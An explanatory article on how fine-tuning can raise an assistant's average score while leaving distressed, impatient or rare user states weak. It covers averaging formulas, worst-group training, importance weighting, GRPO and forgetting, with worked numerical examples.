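# Fine-tuning that improves typical outputs and leaves hard cases weak

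## What the failure is and how an average score hides it

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Developers use it to turn a general language model into an assistant, and it usually raises the model's average score on the intended tasks. But the average can rise while the model stays weak, or gets worse, with users who are distressed, confused or impatient, or who write in ways that were rare in the training data.

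Suppose a developer fine-tunes a booking assistant on thousands of conversations in which the customer is polite and gives the whole request at once, such as "I want to reserve a train for 2 people." The assistant learns to go straight to the booking system, where it finds the train, books two seats and confirms. Then a customer presses send too early, and the message reads "I want to res". The assistant should ask a short question, but nothing in its training conversations called for one. It may instead book a restaurant table or make up a date. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives both messages as examples and reports that small models trained only on cooperative users gained much less with difficult users than with cooperative ones.

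### Two ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good replies. The developer collects pairs of a prompt x and a good reply y, then adjusts the model to make those replies more probable. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to minimise as the mean of −log π(y | x) over all pairs, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to reply y after prompt x. This term is near zero when the model already gives the demonstrated reply a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the calculation, so the customer's words serve only as context (Lambert,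 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Lambert also advises choosing prompts that resemble those the model will receive in use. A set of polite, complete requests does not resemble the messages of a customer who writes in fragments.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The aim is to maximize the expected reward over the training prompts, usually minus a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. For a booking, a program can compute the reward by checking whether the right reservation is in the database. No program can check tact that way, so developers ask people which of two replies they prefer and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choice. In the standard form, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 /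 (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two replies. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Developers then train the assistant on these predicted preferences, which Lambert describes as at best a proxy for the real objective.

Both methods optimise a mean over the training prompts. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training conversations come from calm customers and 10 from customers who send fragments. Those 10 conversations supply 1% of the terms in that mean, however badly the model handles them at the start. The state mix is the share of the training data that comes from each kind of user.

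### User states and fixed traits

A user state is the condition a user is in during a conversation, such as calm, distressed, impatient or confused. Age and nationality are not states, because they stay the same from one message to the next. Personality traits are not states either, because psychologists treat them as patterns that hold over time and across situations. A person's state can differ a lot from their usual personality. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites figures in which differences between people account for only 18% to 33% of the variance in momentary expressions of personality. The rest comes from variation within the same person from one moment to another and from measurement error.

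*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a student, John, who emails a professor once when he has been stuck for hours and is starting to panic, and again when he has two promising ideas and wants to talk them over. His personality is the same in both emails. The paper borrows a formula from psychology in which what an observer sees in a text is the sum of a trait component that is fixed for the person, a state component that is specific to the person in that context, and measurement error.

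A user's state can change which reply is right, even when the words are the same. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, point out that a user who writes "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks" may be anxious about side effects, confidently tracking progress or quietly thinking of stopping, and that each calls for a different answer. *STALE* (2026), a paper on the memory of language-model agents, defines user state as hidden and changing, with each message giving only a partial view of it.

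A breakdown by age or country therefore can't show how a model performs in each user state, because every age group contains both calm and distressed conversations. The evaluator has to infer the state from the text or set it in advance with a user simulator, a language model instructed to play the user. The groups consist of conversations, or parts of conversations, rather than people. Luo and colleagues treat the user's next state as depending on both the previous state and the system's last action. This fits common experience, since a customer who was calm at the first message may be impatient after the third failed booking.

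### The averaging formula

An aggregate metric is one score averaged over all test cases. When the test cases mirror real use, it equals

average score = sum over states of (prevalence of the state × score in that state),

where prevalence is the share of real users or messages that belong to the state. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, use the same sum for benchmarks, with subject areas in the place of states. Their example is a biology test in which one area supplies most of the questions: a model that is good only at that area will appear to be good at biology.

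The numbers in the following table are invented. They give the percentage of conversations that an assistant handles successfully before and after fine-tuning.

| User state | Prevalence | Before | After | Change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 95% | 70 | 90 | +20 | +19.00 |
| Impatient | 4% | 50 | 52 | +2 | +0.08 |
| Distressed | 1% | 40 | 25 | −15 | −0.15 |
| All users | 100% | 68.9 | 87.8 | +18.9 | +18.93 |

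Before fine-tuning, the average is 0.95 × 70 + 0.04 × 50 + 0.01 × 40 = 68.9. Afterwards, it is 0.95 × 90 + 0.04 × 52 + 0.01 × 25 = 87.8. The success rate for distressed users falls by 15 points, more than a third of its earlier value, which lowers the average by only 0.15 points. With this mix of users, a one-point gain among calm users would offset a 95-point fall among distressed ones. If the assistant had failed every distressed user after fine-tuning, the average would still have been 87.6.

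Giving each state equal weight also hides the loss, since the plain mean of the three scores rises from 53.3 to 55.7. The loss does show up in the worst-group score (the score in the group where the model does worst), which drops from 40 to 25.

An average score counts a mishandled crisis and a missed restaurant table as the same loss. A developer who simply wants as many successful conversations as possible should still prefer the fine-tuned assistant, which in a million conversations would succeed about 189,000 more times, even after 1,500 additional failures with distressed users. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) similarly point out that serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so poor performance in a small group can cause a disproportionate share of the harm.

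The weights in the formula can differ between the training data, the test set and real use. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe training and deployment as two mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. If the developer of the booking assistant takes the test conversations from the same collection of polite conversations as the training data, distressed users have a weight of zero and failures with them cannot affect the score. The proportions can also shift after release. On the day of a rail strike, the invented 95%, 4% and 1% might become 60%, 25% and 15%, and the same fine-tuned assistant's average would fall from 87.8 to 70.8.

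The table labels each conversation with its state, but test data rarely has such labels. Hidden stratification occurs when data contains unlabelled groups on which a model performs very differently. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that it can make even a test on fresh data falsely reassuring, because the larger groups dominate the total. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of what models know about rare subjects, finds that standard leaderboards seldom report scores by group.

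Measuring the loss would take more data as well as labels. If 1% of conversations are distressed, a representative test of 1,000 contains about 10 of them. A 40% success rate measured on 10 conversations has a standard error of about 15 points, which is as large as the loss in the table. Reducing that error to 5 points takes about 96 distressed conversations, which would require either a representative sample of about 9,600 or a test set that deliberately includes more of them.

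### Three outcomes and three causes

When fine-tuning helps users in the common state, the score for a rare state can rise by less, stay the same, or fall. In the table, the score for impatient users rose by 2 points, against 20 for the common state, and the score for distressed users fell. The gap between common and rare widens in all three cases, but only if the score falls would some users have been better off with the old model. "The model failed to improve for these people" and "the model got worse for them" are therefore separate claims and need separate evidence. A score taken only after fine-tuning supports neither. On its own, the score of 25 for distressed users is compatible with an earlier score of 10, 25 or 40, so someone has to test the model with users in the same state before and after fine-tuning.

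The simplest cause is that the state is missing from the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues, writing about classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories), define this as a group with zero probability in training and a positive probability in use. The effect on such a state depends on how the habits learned from other users carry over. A booking assistant that has become better at searching timetables may serve everyone better, including people who send fragments, but it may serve those people worse if it has also stopped asking questions.

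Alternatively, the training set may include the state with good replies, but other examples outweigh it. For example, 10 conversations show the assistant answering a fragment with a question, while 990 show it booking at once. A change to the model that makes the 990 slightly more likely and the 10 much less likely can still improve the mean, and when it does, training will favour that change.

The data can also include the rare state but train the model to respond to it wrongly. Perhaps the clerks who wrote the example replies guessed at the missing half of the sentence, or the raters preferred a soothing answer to one that told a distressed person where to find help. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe the equivalent in medical imaging, which they call annotation disparity. In their example, a program extracts disease labels from radiology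 reports, and the quality of the labels varies with the language of the report.

A reward model makes an error with distressed users when it ranks a worse reply to such a user above a better one. Low rewards for all replies to these users are not an error in themselves, because the preference formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a given message leaves the formula's result unchanged. Harry and colleagues propose a stricter test, that the same reply should earn the same score whoever the user is. That seems too strict given their own example, because if panicking John needs reassurance that confident John does not, one reply can hardly be equally good for both.

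Each cause may need a different remedy, as Jones and Glocker say of the mechanisms they describe. Giving distressed conversations more weight in training can help if other conversations outweighed them. It does nothing if the training data contains no distressed conversations, and if the example replies are bad, it reinforces them. The change in performance after fine-tuning is a poor guide to the cause, because performance on distressed conversations can improve, stay the same or get worse even when the training data has none.

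### What each kind of evidence can establish

We can't tell what caused a gap between groups from the gap alone. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor will generally score differently across groups whose data differ. "I want to res" contains less information than a full request, so some of the gap in the booking case would remain under any training.

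Researchers can prove, under stated assumptions, that training on an average will make performance in a rare state worse or let it lag behind the rest. These proofs are good evidence about mechanism, but whether a particular chatbot meets the assumptions is a separate empirical question.

A controlled experiment can tie an outcome to a cause by keeping the model and task fixed, changing only the training data, and scoring every state before and after the change. Adding examples of a missing state in increasing amounts then shows how much of the weakness came from its absence and how much remains while it is rare. Classifier test cases often all have group labels, which makes the worst-group score easy to compute, but applying the result to a conversational model requires a further inference.

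Tests with simulated users hold the task fixed and vary the user's behaviour, which rules out the possibility that a model scores lower with distressed or impatient people because they bring harder tasks. However, most of these tests examine a finished product. Without a score from before fine-tuning, they can show that the model performs poorly with such users, but not whether fine-tuning introduced the weakness or failed to remove it. Without access to the training data, they also provide little evidence about the cause. Their value also depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real people in those states.

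Records from deployed chatbots are the best source on prevalence and on what happened to users. They are weak on causes, and they can mislead because the assistant's replies affect which users end up in which state. Suppose a fine-tuned booking assistant now settles all the easy requests before anyone loses patience. The customers who still become impatient are those with hard requests, so the score among impatient customers can fall even though no customer received a worse reply than before.

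## Theory: why training on an average leaves rare states weak

### How hard each state pulls

Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and L_s(θ) for its mean loss (its error) on training conversations in state s. Average-loss training, whose technical name is empirical risk minimisation, looks for the θ that minimises

average loss = sum over states of p_s × L_s(θ),

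where p_s is the state's share of the training data. It proceeds in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises, and moves θ the opposite way. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients,

gradient of the average loss = sum over states of p_s × gradient of L_s(θ).

Each state therefore contributes its own gradient, weighted by its share of the training data. In the booking example, 990 conversations are calm and 10 come from customers who send fragments, so the gradient for fragments would have to be 99 times as large as the calm one to contribute equally.

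Having a small share of the training data does little harm to fragment conversations when their gradient agrees with the gradient from calm ones, as when better timetable searches help everyone. The calm gradient also shrinks as the model improves on calm conversations, so fragments supply a growing part of the gradient that remains. The small share does harm when the gradients conflict. For example, an assistant might have a single parameter θ that sets how readily it asks questions. Calm customers do best at θ = −1 and fragment senders at θ = +1, and each group's loss is the squared distance from its best setting. The average loss is lowest at θ = −0.98, where the loss is 0.0004 for calm customers and 3.92 for fragment senders.

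If this assistant started at θ = 0, where both losses were 1, fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the loss for fragment senders. If it started at θ = −2, where their loss was 9, fine-tuning more than halved it. The objective and the end point are the same in both cases, so the averaging argument predicts a gap between the groups but not whether fine-tuning raises or lowers the rare group's loss.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the same toy problem and a harsher variant in which the loss is the distance instead of its square. In that variant, the setting with the lowest average loss is exactly −1, and fragment senders don't affect it until they make up half the data.

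### The worst-group objective

Worst-group training replaces the sum with a maximum. It looks for the θ that minimises

worst-group loss = the largest L_s(θ) over all states s.

The formula no longer contains the shares p_s. In the toy problem, the solution is θ = 0, where both groups have a loss of 1. The average loss is then 1 instead of about 0.04, so a developer who cares equally about every conversation would reject this solution.

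Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, derive this objective by looking for the model that does best under the least favourable mix of groups. The average loss is linear in the shares, so the least favourable mix consists entirely of one group. A model with a low worst-group loss therefore keeps a low average loss however the proportions change, including when the rail strike fills the queue with impatient customers. Their training method, a form of group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), keeps one weight per group, raises the weight of groups with high current loss, and uses these weights where average-loss training uses p_s.

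Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, which conversations rarely have. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid labels by minimising the mean of (loss − η)² over the training data, counting only examples whose loss exceeds a threshold η. Improving on conversations the model already handles well doesn't lower this mean, and the conversations it handles worst count most. But a conversation can also have a high loss because the example reply is bad. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that high-loss examples planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group.

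### When weights stop mattering

A simpler fix, called importance weighting, keeps the average but multiplies the loss on each fragment by 99. In the toy problem with squared distances, this gives θ = 0, the worst-group solution. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights always exist when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). For non-convex losses, which neural networks have, they construct a counterexample in which the best achievable worst-group loss is 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a solution with a worst-group loss of 1.0.

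A large model, unlike the one-parameter assistant, can ask when a message is a fragment and book when it isn't. But it may also have enough parameters to fit every training example. The average loss, the weighted loss and the worst-group loss are then all close to zero, so the choice of loss no longer determines which model is best. Sagawa and colleagues found this with image and text classifiers, which got at least 99% of training examples right in every group and still did badly on new examples from the worst group. The weakness was in generalisation, since a model can memorise 10 fragments without learning how to handle an eleventh. Sagawa and colleagues use C/√n as a rough estimate of the extra loss on new examples, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. By that estimate, the extra loss for 10 fragments is about ten times that for 990 calm conversations.

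Many different models can fit the training data perfectly. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) tested whether weighting the examples influences which of these models training finds, and found that the influence fades as training continues. The idea came from earlier proofs about linear classifiers. Once such a classifier gets every training example right, training can still reduce the loss by scaling up the parameters. The loss on an example then falls roughly as e^−m, where m is the margin by which the classifier gets it right. Multiplying that loss by 99 is the same as subtracting 4.6 from the margin, because 99 × e^−m = e^−(m − 4.6). That matters when margins are around 5 and hardly at all when they have grown to 500. In the limit, the boundary depends only on where the nearest examples lie.

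Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The class weights changed the networks' decisions early in training, but most of the effect had gone after 1,000 passes through the data. Differently weighted models agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as models that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

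Weights regain some influence under conditions that keep the margins from growing:

- Early stopping ends training before the effect has faded.
- An L2 penalty adds a cost for large parameters. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, with no principled way to choose it.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some effect, for reasons they could not pin down. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

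*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal theory of these observations. Worst-group training has a similar requirement: in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, its large gains came with early stopping or a much stronger L2 penalty than usual. Long training can also make heavy weighting harmful. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) tested balancing the classes by repeating or upweighting the smaller ones, and on two of three datasets the worst-group score rose and then collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to overfitting to the few examples that training repeats most. Removing data from the larger classes avoided the collapse on those two datasets but hurt performance on the third, where it also removed examples of a rare group.

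These results apply less directly to chatbots than to classifiers. Developers typically fine-tune BERT, a small language model, for three or four passes through the data, while Byrd and Lipton needed over 100 passes before the effect of extreme weights settled. A model that writes replies also seldom reaches zero loss, because many different replies suit the same message, and Sagawa and colleagues note that trade-offs between groups arise naturally in models that generate text. Weights should therefore have some effect in ordinary, short fine-tuning. However, they don't add variety, so a model trained on 10 rare conversations with a weight of 99 still has only those 10 to learn from.

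### When badly served users leave

So far the state mix has been fixed. Many services retrain on data from their own users, and users who get poor service may leave. Hashimoto and colleagues model this with one equation for each group:

users in the next round = users now × fraction who stay + new arrivals,

where the fraction who stay falls as the group's loss rises. Say that each round the fraction who leave equals the error rate. A group's size then settles at its arrivals divided by its error rate. With 1,000 arrivals per round, a group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, and a group with a 50% error rate at 2,000. The second group's share falls from half to 17%, and its pull on the next model falls with it.

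Meanwhile, the overall error rate falls from 30%, when the two groups are equal in size, to 17% after the departures, although neither group receives better service than before. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) also notes that in this model overall accuracy can rise because the badly served group makes up a shrinking share of the total.

The loop can start even when the two groups are equal in size. In the toy problem with squared distances, equal numbers put θ at 0 and give both groups a loss of 1. Suppose the fraction of each group that stays is e^−loss. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, θ moves towards it, so more of its members stay and more of the other group's leave. A small difference in numbers grows by about 10% per round. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, more generally, this instability occurs when helping one group harms the other enough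 and users are sensitive enough to the loss. In their simulation, a classifier began with high accuracy on both of two equal groups, but in most runs one group's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds.

There is little evidence for the loop outside simulation. Hashimoto and colleagues collected responses from 1,000 crowd workers, who retyped tweets in one of two dialects using an autocomplete system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers then used these answers to simulate the rounds, because a live experiment would have cost too much.

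The model also treats groups as fixed sets of people, but a user's state changes over time. When a distressed customer leaves after one bad conversation, their future calm conversations are lost too. So departures shrink the share of distressed conversations only if some people are distressed more often than others. The share can also shrink if people stay but stop using the assistant when they are upset.

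### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning can weaken the pull of a rare state further. For answers that a program can check, developers mostly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), according to *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026). GRPO compares the model's attempts at one prompt by giving each an advantage,

advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

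Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all attempts at a prompt fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the prompt then contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. The same happens when all attempts succeed, but then there is little left to learn.

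With 8 attempts and a 2% success rate, the chance that all 8 fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. With a 60% success rate, the chance that all 8 succeed or all 8 fail is 0.6⁸ + 0.4⁸, which is under 2%. If fragments make up 1% of the prompts and succeed 2% of the time, and calm requests make up the rest and succeed 60% of the time, then among prompts that yield any signal, calm requests outnumber fragments by about 650 to 1, compared with 99 to 1 in the data.

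The formula compensates a little by giving a lone success among eight attempts an advantage of about 2.6, compared with about 0.8 for each of five successes. Repetition also helps. Over 20 passes through the data, a prompt with a steady 2% success rate has a 96% chance of producing at least one success. Neither helps on a prompt where the model practically never succeeds. Such a prompt explains why performance fails to improve, but any fall in performance has to come from the updates on other prompts, which change the same parameters.

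A preference model will rarely give identical scores to eight replies to a distressed user. But when all eight replies are poor, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between their scores, so the update can follow noise in the reward model.

### The test on reasoning problems

Researchers can test these ideas in mathematics and programming, where a program can check thousands of attempts at hard problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning by their pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on new problems from the competition collection used to train it, and on MATH500, an easier set.

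| Training steps | Competition, 1 attempt | Competition, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After training, single attempts succeeded much more often, but many attempts together solved fewer problems. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a model of the same size, given many attempts, solved 23 before training and 19 after, all of them among the original 23. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model mostly samples solutions that were already likely, so training reinforces those and seldom finds others. They got similar results with six algorithms.

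A chatbot user normally sees one reply, so if the original model solved a problem only once in 256 attempts, almost everyone who asked would already have gotten a wrong answer. The narrowing matters mainly for later training, which can't reward a correct answer that the model no longer samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the harm in problems where the correct answer is among the model's samples but is not the most common one.

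*ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues (2025), responded within weeks with longer reinforcement learning. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), this let the model solve some problems that the base model (the model before this training) had failed despite extensive sampling. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, point out that large mixed training sets make it hard to tell why such gains occur, so they built a family of programming puzzles in a newly invented language. Their base model solved none in 128 attempts. GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress, as the zero-advantage argument predicts. They then tried giving partial credit for each test case passed before switching to pass/fail. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

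Reinforcing what a model can already do may be enough to produce such gains. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that a solution's chance of success is the product of the success rates of its steps. If a solution has 20 steps and each goes right 70% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, so 256 attempts will probably not produce a success. If training raises each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 12% of the time.

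In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reconcile much of the conflicting evidence. They followed individual problems through ordinary training and found that some initially unsolvable ones became solvable, but a larger number of solvable ones became unsolvable, so the net decline hid real gains. Most of the damage came late in training. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, single-attempt success on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, using a loss that still penalises the failed attempts, coverage on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the base model.

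Cai and colleagues instead gave their models a few worked solutions, written by a stronger model, to problems at the edge of the models' ability, then trained them with GRPO. Success within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test cases that the base models had failed. But the number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models failed about 38 cases that the base models had solved.

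By late 2026, researchers disagreed about how often, and under which training recipes, reinforcement learning adds new abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that the model began to solve after a short training run. The base model could already solve all of them within 64 attempts, yet 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports the opposite pattern over a run of 100 steps: most of the gain in coverage came by step 20, and later training mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. *KARL* (2026) finds that training took search agents beyond what the base model knew. None of these results sets a limit on what models can learn to solve. They suggest that improvement on a rare user state depends on whether the assistant ever responds well to such users during training,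 or gets partial credit or example replies when it does not.

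## Theory: why performance can fall in states the training data leaves out

A user state with no training examples contributes nothing to the average loss. Fine-tuning can still change the model's replies to users in that state, because the model uses the same parameters for all users.

### Two weights and three outcomes

An example is a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, that turns an input (x₁, x₂) into the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 0.5. The training data is a single input, (1, 1), with a target of 2. The model initially outputs 1, which is too low, so each training step raises both weights by the same amount until they reach 1. The table shows the effect on this input and on inputs that the training data left out.

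| Input | Target | Output before | Output after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), in training | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the input (1, −1), the increases in the two weights cancel out, so the error stays the same. For (1, 0), only the first weight affects the output, which rises from 0.5 to 1 whatever the right answer is. The error therefore grows if the right answer is 0.5 and shrinks if it is 1.

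In the booking example, x₁ might indicate that the customer wants a train, x₂ might indicate that the details are complete, and the output might be how readily the assistant books. Training on complete requests then also makes the assistant readier to book for a customer who has given no details and should be asked for them instead. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 would suit both kinds of customer, but weights of 1 and 1 fit the training data equally well.

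A training step on input x changes the output for another input x′ in proportion to their dot product, x₁x′₁ + x₂x′₂. The dot product is 0 for (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 1 for (1, 1) and (1, 0). In a large network, a similar rule holds approximately for small steps, with gradients in place of inputs. Two states' gradients agree when their dot product is positive and conflict when it is negative. If the model already handles a state perfectly, training on other states cannot improve its performance there but can worsen it.

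Performance can fall even when the training examples are all correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple linear classifier trained on correct examples that share a style. Fitting the style can shift the classifier's boundary between right and wrong answers and make previously correct predictions wrong. In the same setting, reinforcement learning with exact gradients avoids the problem if the classifier starts with no preference among equally correct answers.

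### Feature distortion

The early layers of a network turn an input into features, and the last layer turns the features into an answer. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared training all layers of an image classifier with training only the last one. They tested the classifiers on new images of the kind used in training (in-distribution) and on images of a different kind (out-of-distribution). In one dataset, the bears in the training images were black bears and sloth bears, and those in the out-of-distribution images were brown bears and polar bears.

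| Layers trained | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last first, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A small example shows how training more layers can hurt. A model computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and multiplies it by a last-layer weight v to get its output. At the start, b₁ = b₂ = 1 and v = 0. The correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the only training input is (1, 0), with a target of 2. If only v is trained, it rises to 2 and the model is right for every input. If all the weights are trained, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 2, with v at about 1.25 and b₁ at about 1.60. The growth in b₁ lets the model fit the training input with a smaller v, but b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is zero throughout training, so the output for (0, 1) is about 1.25 instead of 2.

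Before fine-tuning, the model in this example outputs 0 for everything, so its error on (0, 1) is 2. Training all the weights reduces that error to 0.75, and training only the last layer reduces it to 0. The 7-point gap in Kumar and colleagues' results is also a difference between two ways of training. Their classifiers began with a new, random last layer, so there was no meaningful earlier score to fall from.

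Kumar and colleagues prove the effect for two-layer linear networks, assuming good pretrained features and test inputs that differ enough from the training data. Their experiments fit the theory fairly well. Training all layers did worse than training only the last layer on eight of ten unfamiliar test sets, and the two exceptions closely copied the training data. Stopping early did not close the gap, even when the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose when to stop. Training the last layer before training the whole network helped because the features then changed only about a twentieth as much.

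The effect should be weaker in chatbots. The proven lower bound on the error shrinks as the starting last layer gets closer to the right one, and developers normally start fine-tuning a language model with its already trained last layer.

### Errors that compound

An assistant can also create situations that its training data lacks. Suppose the example conversations come from skilled clerks, who almost never book a restaurant for someone who wanted a train, so no example shows how to answer a customer who is annoyed about such a mistake. If the assistant makes the mistake, it receives a message unlike any in its training data and becomes more likely to make another.

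Training a model to copy an expert's actions is called imitation learning, and supervised fine-tuning on conversations is a case of it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the probability per turn that the model departs from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert reaches, and let each turn cost between 0 and 1. Over T turns,

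expected cost of the model ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of turns at which the model can make its first error, and the other from the number of turns that this error can spoil.

With a 1% error rate per turn, a 50-turn conversation has about a 39% chance of containing at least one error, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39. If errors are isolated, the average conversation has 0.5 bad turns. If every turn after the first error also goes wrong, the average is about 11. Doubling the length to 100 turns raises these averages to 1 and about 37. The bound allows 25 bad turns in 50, so it is loose here, but Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the number of extra errors does grow with the square of the length.

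They also give a bound that grows only linearly:

expected cost of the model ≤ expected cost of the expert + uTε.

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the model reaches, and u is the most bad turns that one error can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If a clerk could always fix a wrong booking within two turns, u would be about 2, and a 1% error rate over 50 turns would add at most one bad turn. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the conversation, u is close to T and the bound is quadratic again.

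To achieve a low error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues collect corrections there. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train the model on the expert's conversations.
2. Let the model hold conversations of its own.
3. Ask the expert what the right reply would have been at each turn.
4. Add these replies to the data, retrain on everything and repeat from step 2.

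The method outperformed earlier ones in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. Using it to train a chatbot would require real or simulated users who react to the model's mistakes, as well as an expert to correct each turn.

Compounding error may explain failures in long chats. But the bounds compare a model with an expert, not with the same model before fine-tuning. An assistant could handle annoyed customers exactly as well as it did before fine-tuning and still succeed less often overall, because it now books too early and annoys more customers.

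### How much each kind of training forgets

Researchers use the term catastrophic forgetting when training on one thing damages abilities a model already had. They usually measure it by training a model on one task and scoring it on others before and after. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured it this way for supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct answers and for reinforcement learning with GRPO. The tasks were following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions and solving arithmetic puzzles. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

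| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
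| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Two of the other tasks were safety tests, but none of the other tasks varied the user's state, so the decline measured in warm-toned models is closer to the booking case.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it has just written. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model had little effect in most cases, and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Supervised training also caused little forgetting when the current model wrote new example answers at the start of each pass through the data. Having the original model write them once, before training, was not enough.

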